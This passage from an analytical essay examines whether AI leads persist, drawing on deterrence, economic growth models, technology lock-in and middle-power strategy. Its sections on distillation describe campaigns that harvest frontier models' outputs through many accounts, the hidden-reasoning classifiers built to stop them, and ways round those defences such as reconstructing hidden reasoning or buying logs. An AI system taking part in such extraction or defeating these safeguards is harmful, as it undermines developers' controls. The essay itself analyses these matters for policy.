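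In Lieber and Press's argument, a rich state with accurate missiles and good sensors might already threaten a small arsenal, even without a lead in AI. Its advantage could last for many years if the weaker state couldn't afford to hide or expand its forces. Goldstein and Salib give no figure for how large an AI lead would be enough. On their account, the leader would have to act before its rival could automate retaliation or spread launch authority more widely, and even a wide gap in AI might not be enough to find submarines.

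### Coercion short of nuclear war

A secure arsenal protects a follower best when the follower's survival is at stake. Winter-Levy argues that the outcomes of disputes between nuclear states depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will accept a greater risk of nuclear war. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength but little ability to coerce it on matters it cares deeply about. Economic sanctions, cyberattacks and information campaigns have a poor record against nuclear states, and better AI would have to make them much more effective to change that.

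A nuclear arsenal protects a follower's allies and interests abroad much less than its own territory. Goldstein and Salib think that if the United States lost the AGI race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The leader could therefore use its better AI to win proxy wars, which nuclear powers have usually fought without nuclear threats.

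Even attacks on a nuclear state's own territory don't always bring nuclear retaliation. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* recounts how Ukraine used cheap drones in June 2025 to destroy Russian strategic bombers at their bases. Russia had long said that a conventional attack on such forces could provoke a nuclear response, but it did not use nuclear weapons. A state that leads in AI could exploit the same reluctance by making a series of demands or attacks, each too small to justify nuclear war. To resist these, the follower would need conventional forces and cyber defences that could inflict losses on the leader at each step.

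## When an early lead grows and when followers close it

A first-mover advantage is a benefit an actor gets from having been first, beyond the current value of its technology. In 1988 the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery traced such advantages to three sources. A pioneer can gain experience or patents that keep its technology ahead, buy up scarce resources before rivals need them, and win customers who later find it difficult or expensive to leave. In AI, the scarce resources include advanced chips and researchers who know how to train frontier models.

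Followers have advantages of their own, and an early lead shrinks when these outweigh the pioneer's. Copying an invention usually costs less than making it, because the pioneer has already paid for the experiments that failed. A follower can also wait to see what customers want. And a pioneer that has invested heavily in one approach may be slow to switch to a better one.

### A model of two economies

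*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models this contest between a leading and a following economy. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead that the follower could not realistically overcome in time to restore the balance. The advantage is in income, so it doesn't amount to the world domination implied by Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage".

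The model tracks three gaps. The technology gap compares how productive the two economies' methods are, the deployment gap compares how widely they use AI, and the hardware gap compares the chips, data centres and energy available to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of 0 means the two are level and a gap of 0.1 means the leader is about 10 percent ahead.

These gaps affect one another. Wider use of AI produces data and experience that improve the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware. But the gaps tend to shrink as ideas spread, markets become saturated and the follower builds data centres too.

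If investment responds quickly, the ratio of the two sides' incomes per person is the technology ratio times the deployment ratio. A leader ten times ahead in both would have 100 times the follower's income per person. Sytsma assumes that AI can do any work a person can and that its owners never lose control of it, so the model describes a world with AGI.

### The condition for a widening gap

When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended, two equations describe what happens next:

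yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Rate at which the technology gap shrinks (if negative) or grows (if positive) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Rate at which the deployment gap shrinks by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
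| β | How strongly a lead in deployment improves the leader's technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How strongly a lead in technology widens the leader's deployment | 0 to 1 |

If technology tends to diffuse, λx is negative. The technology gap then grows only if the deployment gap is large enough to outweigh the leaks, and the deployment gap grows only if the technology gap is large enough. Both can happen at once only when

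βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the feedback loop between deployment and technology, and the right side is the strength of the forces that shrink the two gaps. If λx is positive, the technology gap grows even without feedback from deployment, as it might if better AI sped up AI research.

In Sytsma's "development flywheel" case, the gap widens even though technology diffuses. Both λx and λz are −0.2, so either gap by itself would shrink by nearly a fifth a year. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so βρ is 0.81, about 20 times λxλz (0.04). A leader that starts 10 percent ahead in both technology and deployment is 21 percent ahead after one year and 47 percent after two.

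In the converging case, which he calls a scaling wall, λx and λz are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product βρ is therefore 0.005, well below λxλz, which is 0.0625. The same 10 percent lead shrinks to about 4 percent after five years.

Both calculations assume that hardware never runs short. In the flywheel case it soon would, because the deployment gap grows faster than the hardware gap. The gap between the economies then widens only if

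βμ > λx(λh + μ)

where μ measures how strongly extra income raises investment in hardware, and λh is the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself. In the flywheel case μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The leader still pulls away, but the technology gap takes about four and a half years to double instead of one. A shortage of chips therefore slows the leader without necessarily helping the follower, which has less income to spend on chips.

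### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different inputs. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. Across these eight settings, 20 to 24 percent of runs converged, and 39 to 62 percent reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. In the remaining runs the gap was widening slowly, and by year 20 the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer.

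With fast investment, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent but hardly changed the share that converged. In this model, the size of an early lead affects how far apart the two economies get, but whether they move apart at all depends on the feedbacks.

Technology growth was self-reinforcing (λx was positive) in 96 percent of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap. Another 80 runs reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two through the flywheel alone. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to that gap as about ten years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it.

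### Why these shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew each input from a range he had chosen, with every value equally likely. The range for λx is −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of it is positive. Any run with a positive λx diverges whatever its other inputs, so his choice of range meant that most runs were bound to diverge.

The lower end of that range comes from studies of how quickly research loses its value, but the upper end is more speculative. It starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma then assumes that only the leader has automated its research, that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage stays with the leader.

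The ranges for β and ρ also make divergence likely. Both run from 0 to 1 because there is no evidence to narrow them. If both are at the midpoint of 0.5, βρ is 0.25, more than twice the largest λxλz that the ranges allow when technology diffuses.

The results depend heavily on what one assumes about λx. About 2,500 runs would have had a positive λx, and 78 percent of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5 percent of the others. Someone who gave self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx) a 20 percent chance, and kept everything else the same, would expect a hundredfold gap about 20 percent of the time instead of 51 percent. Sytsma presents the results as patterns in the model, not as forecasts.

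### How followers copy frontier models

Diffusion is the main force working against a growing lead, and much of the debate about diffusion in AI concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) describes a report in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to collect training data in over 16 million exchanges. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

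Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains why copying the leading models takes less computing power than developing them. American companies have no better model to learn from, so they now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model finds solutions by trial and error. A follower can train on those solutions without repeating the search. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

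A follower also needs less computing power, because the American company's chips generate the data. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that after one Chinese developer has absorbed these gains, others can distil its models freely.

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of a 13-month lag. ChinaTalk reports that the institute had little evidence to calibrate this estimate, and cites DeepSeek's distillation experiments as an example. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

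Others doubt that the known campaigns achieved so much. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as routine work, such as using a model to clean up existing data. It calls the impact of the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February "very mixed", but notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much use went undetected. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industry. According to the article, distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities.

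Followers can also learn without access to a rival's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Just knowing that something is possible can persuade other laboratories to work on it.

Waiting makes some inputs cheaper too. ChinaTalk reports that frontier laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and training environments, which suppliers often sell to others for far less a few months later. It therefore suggests that following the United States closely is probably worth more than 6.5 months to Chinese laboratories. Some fast following still depends on hardware. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire says the White House accused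 Moonshot of training Kimi K3 with distilled data and with banned American chips in Thailand.

### The new defences against distillation

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. Both now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated classifiers to look for attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Both companies reported these figures themselves and have a commercial interest in discouraging copying.

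Even a large cut could leave a lot of data. Anthropic counted 180 million messages over five months. A 90 percent cut would leave 18 million, which is more than the total in Anthropic's February report. A 99 percent cut would leave 1.8 million, more than twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, though matching a frontier model takes far more data than improving a small one. Messages without the full reasoning may also teach a model less.

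Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions. Hiding the reasoning also offers less protection when Claude edits files or runs tests for a programmer, because those actions remain visible and a follower can check whether the resulting code works.

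Chinese developers can also get the data from someone else. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign buyers have been purchasing logs of conversations from legitimate accounts. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they raise the cost or make the copied models worse.

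Hindustan Times reports that the defences might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. In Sytsma's terms, a leading company would give up some income and deployment, which help a lead grow, to slow diffusion.

### Catching up without overtaking

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that advantages in AI "evaporate in months", so governments should not give up safety rules to gain them. He cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. Percentages are a poor measure of the gap, but individual capabilities do spread quickly. The United States has stayed ahead by replacing each lost advantage with a new one.

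A country's lead in AI can last much longer than any one company's. On Epoch AI's capability index, Chinese models trailed American models by at least four months throughout the period from 2023 to December 2025. American companies catch up with one another much faster. In AISI's cyber tests, for example, OpenAI matched Anthropic's breakthrough within weeks.

One reason may be that distillation gives a follower only what the leader already has. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. Another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House, so the ban is not clear evidence that copying holds a company back.

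Sytsma's model can explain a lead that neither grows without limit nor disappears. In his simulations, the leader's outside advantages fade after the head start. If one of them lasts, such as better access to chips, it keeps widening the gap while copying keeps shrinking it. With no feedback from deployment, the technology gap settles at

φ / (−λx)

where φ is the amount the lasting advantage adds each year. If φ is 0.06 and λx is −0.3, the gap settles at 0.2, a lead of 22 percent. Halving the rate of copying doubles the gap to 0.4, a lead of 49 percent. This fits the estimates that Chinese laboratories would be about twice as far behind without distillation, although nobody derived those estimates from this model.

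The lasting advantage may grow if AI income pays for more chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. An income gap like that could support a lasting lead in hardware. But the Chinese government could pay for hardware that its companies can't afford, and Sytsma thinks China's ability to build infrastructure and deploy AI widely might give it an advantage even without the best models.

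### AI-assisted research

Followers would find it much harder to catch up if the leader's AI greatly sped up the leader's research. The leader may already get more help from AI than public rankings suggest, because those rankings leave out unreleased models. The leader also has more chips to test the ideas that AI produces.

But AI research consists mostly of software work, and ChinaTalk argues that China is closest to the United States in autonomous coding. Coding also appears to be what Chinese companies have copied most. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report came from a MiniMax campaign focused on coding. A follower whose coding models are nearly as good gets most of the same help with research, so faster research doesn't necessarily mean a longer lead. For the highest values of λx, Sytsma assumes instead that the leader has automated its research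 and the follower hasn't.

If AI-assisted research were already making leads grow, we might expect the lag to lengthen, but there is little sign of this so far. 80,000 Hours puts the current lag at six and a half months, slightly below Epoch AI's average up to the end of 2025, and AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capability has fallen. Tom's Hardware expects the Chinese lag to grow because of tighter limits on chips and distillation, not because of AI-assisted research.

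A follower that stays the same number of months behind the leader can still fall further behind in capability, because each month brings a larger proportional gain when AI progresses faster, as it has recently. AI assistance may be one cause of the faster progress, but so may larger computing budgets, and the length of the lag isn't enough to tell their effects apart.

Evidence from ordinary software development suggests that better coding tools may speed up research less than expected. In a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI tools increased the code developers wrote far more than the software they released. The study did not cover AI research, but AI laboratories may face a similar bottleneck because they must test new ideas on scarce chips.

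### When the follower has to act

The cause of a growing lead also determines how much a follower can do about it. Sytsma simulated followers that respond only once the leader has five times their income. Their most forceful response slows the leader's research and limits its hardware, for example by restricting its supply chains. When technology growth was not self-reinforcing, this response prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases that would otherwise have reached one, but when growth was self-reinforcing, it did so in only 12 percent.

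Acting earlier helped the follower more than acting more forcefully. With self-reinforcing technology, the strongest response succeeded about 25 percent of the time if the follower began it early. But a follower that acts early has less evidence that the gap will keep growing, and it may provoke a conflict over a lead that copying would have closed. The model leaves out retaliation and alliances, so it can't be used to compare the risk of provoking a conflict with the risk of waiting.

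## Standards, switching costs and lock-in

A leader that has lost its technical advantage can still keep its users if the burden of switching outweighs the benefit of a rival's product. Economists call this lock-in. A lead of a few months could bring years of income and influence if users make commitments during those months that are hard to undo.

### Arthur's model of adoption

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur explained lock-in with a model in which two technologies compete and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. This property is called increasing returns. *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway gauge, which is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting railways use it.

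Suppose buyers arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to prefer technology A or technology B. Each buyer values their favourite at 10 points and the other at 7.5, and every earlier buyer of a technology adds one point to its value. Everyone buys their favourite as long as neither technology is more than two buyers ahead. Once A is three buyers ahead, its three extra points outweigh the 2.5-point preference for B, so every later buyer chooses A.

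| Buyers so far | Chance that A takes the market |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One, who preferred A | 67% |
| Two, who both preferred A | 83% |
| Three, who all preferred A | 100% |

The two technologies are equally good, so the order in which buyers happen to arrive decides which one wins. On average, it takes only nine buyers to determine the winner.

A head start can decide the winner instead of luck. If three people buy A before B goes on sale, A always wins. Even if B is four points better for everyone, A can still win, though it needs seven early buyers to be sure of it. Arthur concluded that the winning technology is not necessarily the efficient one, that nobody can predict which technology will win from supply and demand alone, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge the winner.

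This result requires returns that keep increasing. If earlier buyers could never add more than two points to a technology's value, people who preferred B would go on buying it and both technologies would survive. Arthur's model also has no company that owns B and could cut its price to attract the first buyers.

### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous supposed case of lock-in. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that its layout, designed in the 1870s partly to stop typewriters from jamming, had survived because typists learned it and employers bought the machines that typists knew. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which found that faster typing on Dvorak's layout would repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

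The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this account in 1990. They found that the Navy had compared its groups of typists unfairly, and that Dvorak himself may have helped run the experiments. In a more careful government study in 1956, typists retrained on Dvorak's layout needed about a month to regain their old speed, and then improved less with further practice than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Other studies found an advantage of a few percent for Dvorak's layout.

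IIASA, the research institute in Austria where Arthur developed his model, still presents QWERTY as an inferior design that won, despite Liebowitz and Margolis's rebuttal. They were right that the evidence for a large loss from QWERTY is weak, but they did not prove that markets always choose the best standard. A keyboard that is a few percent worse can last for a century because retraining everyone would cost more than it gained. It is harder to find clear cases where a much worse standard survived, so lock-in is more likely to protect an AI product that is slightly behind than one that is far behind.

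### When switching pays

A user gains from switching if

monthly gain × months the gain lasts > cost of switching

Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a month on AI. The table shows how long the firm would take to recover the cost of switching to an equally good but cheaper supplier.

| Cost of switching | Rival is 10% cheaper | Rival is 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 month | 3 days |
| $100,000 | 10 months | About 5 weeks |
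| $1 million | 8 years | 11 months |

The same calculation applies when a rival supplier offers a better model. If the better model is worth $10,000 a month and switching costs $100,000, its advantage must last more than ten months to justify the switch. If followers catch up in six months, the firm does better to wait for its current supplier to improve. Fast catch-up can therefore strengthen lock-in by giving users less reason to switch to each new leader. A large price difference lasts longer, so it is a better reason to switch.

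### Chips and programming tools

Switching costs are probably highest for chips. Programmers have spent nearly 20 years writing code and tools for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. To use another company's chips, they must rewrite or translate much of that code, then test and tune it again. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, met repeated technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. Huawei's hardware was also weaker, so leaving CUDA was only part of the difficulty.

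The biggest users can switch from Nvidia's chips more easily because rewriting a program costs about the same whether it will run on a thousand chips or a million. Google trains its models on chips of its own design, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia.

Export controls can also weaken lock-in, because a customer who can't buy Nvidia's chips has to switch despite the cost. In December 2025 President Trump allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. The political scientist and former Pentagon official Colin Kahl explains in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that "good enough" chips were meant to earn money for American companies and reinforce American standards without endangering the American lead. But the same chips help Chinese companies build and run better models, so selling more of them strengthens lock-in at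 the expense of the lead.

### Models and agents

Models are easier to replace. Many AI developers, including DeepSeek, accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a programmer can sometimes change models by editing a few lines of code. A company can also put a layer of software between its applications and the model, which lets it change the model without rewriting the applications. It still has to check that its instructions work equally well with the new model.

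Evidence on how often customers switch is mixed. On Vercel, the multi-model platform, open-weight models' share of tokens rose by seven percentage points between June and July 2026. But in a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11 percent of teams had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Vercel's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more often than most. The teams in the survey may have stayed because switching was expensive, or because their supplier kept improving.

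Agents may be harder to replace than models. A firm that uses agents for its accounts gives them access to records, permission to make payments and instructions for hundreds of special cases. Its security staff approve the arrangement, and the agents build up a history of past decisions. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, some said they had become more reluctant to switch models after tuning their agents' instructions and safeguards to a particular one.

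Common standards remove some of the work of switching models. OpenAI and Google have adopted the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 as a shared way of connecting models to data and tools. A firm can reuse those connections with another model, but it may not be able to transfer its history from the old one, and it must test everything again.

Switching costs could make the gains from a brief lead last for years. Suppose 5 percent of firms install their first agents each month, and for six months only the leader's are good enough. The leader signs up 30 percent of all firms. If a tenth of these customers leave each year, it still has about 18 percent of all firms five years later, even if rivals' agents have been just as good for most of that time. If half leave each year, it keeps only 1 percent. Agents are too new for anyone to know which rate is closer to the truth.

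### Where cheap and open models spread

A follower can win users by being cheaper or by publishing its models. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, found that Chinese models made up about 17 percent of downloads on the site in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American models. Downloads do not measure use, since a model downloaded once can sit unused or serve a million customers. The lead Sinolytics found for Chinese models on OpenRouter does reflect use, but free offers inflated it. Neither source covers the many firms that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

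Kahl thinks the difference between the best American and Chinese models is already marginal for many everyday jobs, such as translating documents or writing routine code. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies stay ahead in advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology around the world and put AI into machines and factories. *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), a Daily Caller opinion article, goes further and claims that China is competing only to spread its own AI cheaply and efficiently, not to develop the best. That seems inconsistent with the effort Chinese developers put into matching each American release.

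The popularity of Chinese open-weight models doesn't necessarily give China power. Someone who has downloaded one can run it on American chips, modify it and keep using it whatever the Chinese government does. The developer may earn nothing from that use and can't threaten to stop it. China would gain more if the models brought users to Chinese chips, cloud services or technical standards, which are harder to leave. It also gains whenever a free Chinese model takes income that an American company would have spent on research.

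The United States could respond by competing on openness too. Semafor's *US should prepare for possibility of losing AI race to China* (2025) reports that two experts writing in Foreign Affairs in June 2025 advised the country to make its models more open and attractive in case it lost its lead.

### Exporting whole AI systems

Both governments are trying to win other countries over before those countries build on a rival's technology. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the American lead as a "narrow—and likely diminishing—window" for shaping how AI spreads. An American executive order of July 2025 set up a programme to promote exports of complete packages, including chips, models and applications. A country that buys the whole package would have to replace several connected parts to switch suppliers.

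The United States also leads Pax Silica, an agreement on supply chains for minerals, chips, computing power and models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counts 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. China launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2026 with 29 founding members, and Kazakhstan joined both groups.

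In August, Reuters reported on a draft American letter telling governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether the State Department ever sent the letter. Brookings points out that the wording is broad enough to cover projects unrelated to China, such as a joint effort by Europe and Japan. If officials want exclusivity, they may doubt that the quality of American technology alone will keep other countries loyal.

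China has been trying to sell complete systems as well. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project based on Huawei chips and a DeepSeek model, but soon withdrew her remarks about Huawei. Such announcements are a poor measure of lock-in, which begins only when hospitals, ministries and companies build their work around the technology. There is little public information about how far that has gone.

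### Renting the best or running a weaker model

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

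Customers could still use Anthropic's older models during those 19 days, so most lost only the difference between the best model and the next best. A country cut off from every American model would lose much more. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) warns that AI capabilities, unlike weapons or energy, "cannot be stockpiled", because each request depends on computers that someone else controls. This is true of rented models, but a country can store a copy of an open-weight model and run it for as long as it has working chips.

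Whether it is worthwhile to run a weaker model or keep one in reserve depends on the gap in quality and the risk of losing access to the best one. Suppose that, after costs, renting the best model is worth 100 a year to a country and running a weaker one is worth 90. If the supplier withdraws the rented model for a year, the country loses that 100 and a further 200 from disruption. It could also rent the best model and pay an extra 5 to keep the weaker one ready.

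| Chance of losing access for the year | Rent only | Run the weaker model only | Rent, with the weaker model ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97 | 90 | 94.9 |
| 5% | 85 | 90 | 94.5 |
| 20% | 40 | 90 | 93 |

Renting alone is best when the risk is very small, and the combination is best at the higher risks if the country can switch models immediately. If the weaker model were worth only 50, running it alone would be better than renting alone only when the risk was above 17 percent.

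Winter-Levy and Leicht describe three strategies for countries such as Britain, France and India. These countries can ally closely with one of the two leading powers, bargain with both, or try to build frontier AI themselves. Winter-Levy and Leicht think the success of each strategy will depend above all on how much the best AI matters "in comparison with second-best alternatives". They advise against any choice that would rule out importing frontier AI, and warn that an underfunded attempt to build it could leave a country close to the frontier without reaching it.

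Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game* (Austrian Institute for International Affairs), is more optimistic about coming second. He argues that two separate contests are under way. The United States and China are racing for the frontier, where being second is a growing strategic loss. For everyone else, he argues, open-weight models are good enough for most of what a state wants, including logistics, industrial automation and battlefield targeting, so these states should concentrate on using AI well and choosing whom to depend on. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) likewise argues that models "near the front of the pack" are enough for most uses, though some military systems may need to be milliseconds faster than an enemy's.

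Späth's argument is persuasive for logistics and factories, where nobody is trying to make the AI fail. It is more doubtful for targeting, because a model that is good enough against one army may not be good enough against another with better decoys. Winter-Levy and Leicht raise a similar problem with cyber and biological threats, where a model behind the frontier might be sufficient for attack but not for defence. Kahl also sees the two leaders differently from Späth, arguing that they are competing in several fields at once and that each could lead in some of them.

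Running a weaker model does not make a country independent. By Späth's figures, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union around 5 percent. Japan's Noetra project is developing Japanese models for robots and factories, but according to Brookings it plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which remain subject to American controls. Brookings suggests stockpiling chips, making software easy to move and holding open-weight models in reserve. It also recommends focusing on hospitals, power grids and other systems where buyers care more about who controls the AI than about its price.

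This strategy needs a steady supply of good open-weight models. Späth says these models now catch up with closed ones each time within three to six months, partly through distillation, but he notes that this is an observation about recent years and not a law. If the leading companies managed to block distillation, countries that rely on open models could be left with the ones they had already downloaded, which would fall further behind with every new frontier release.
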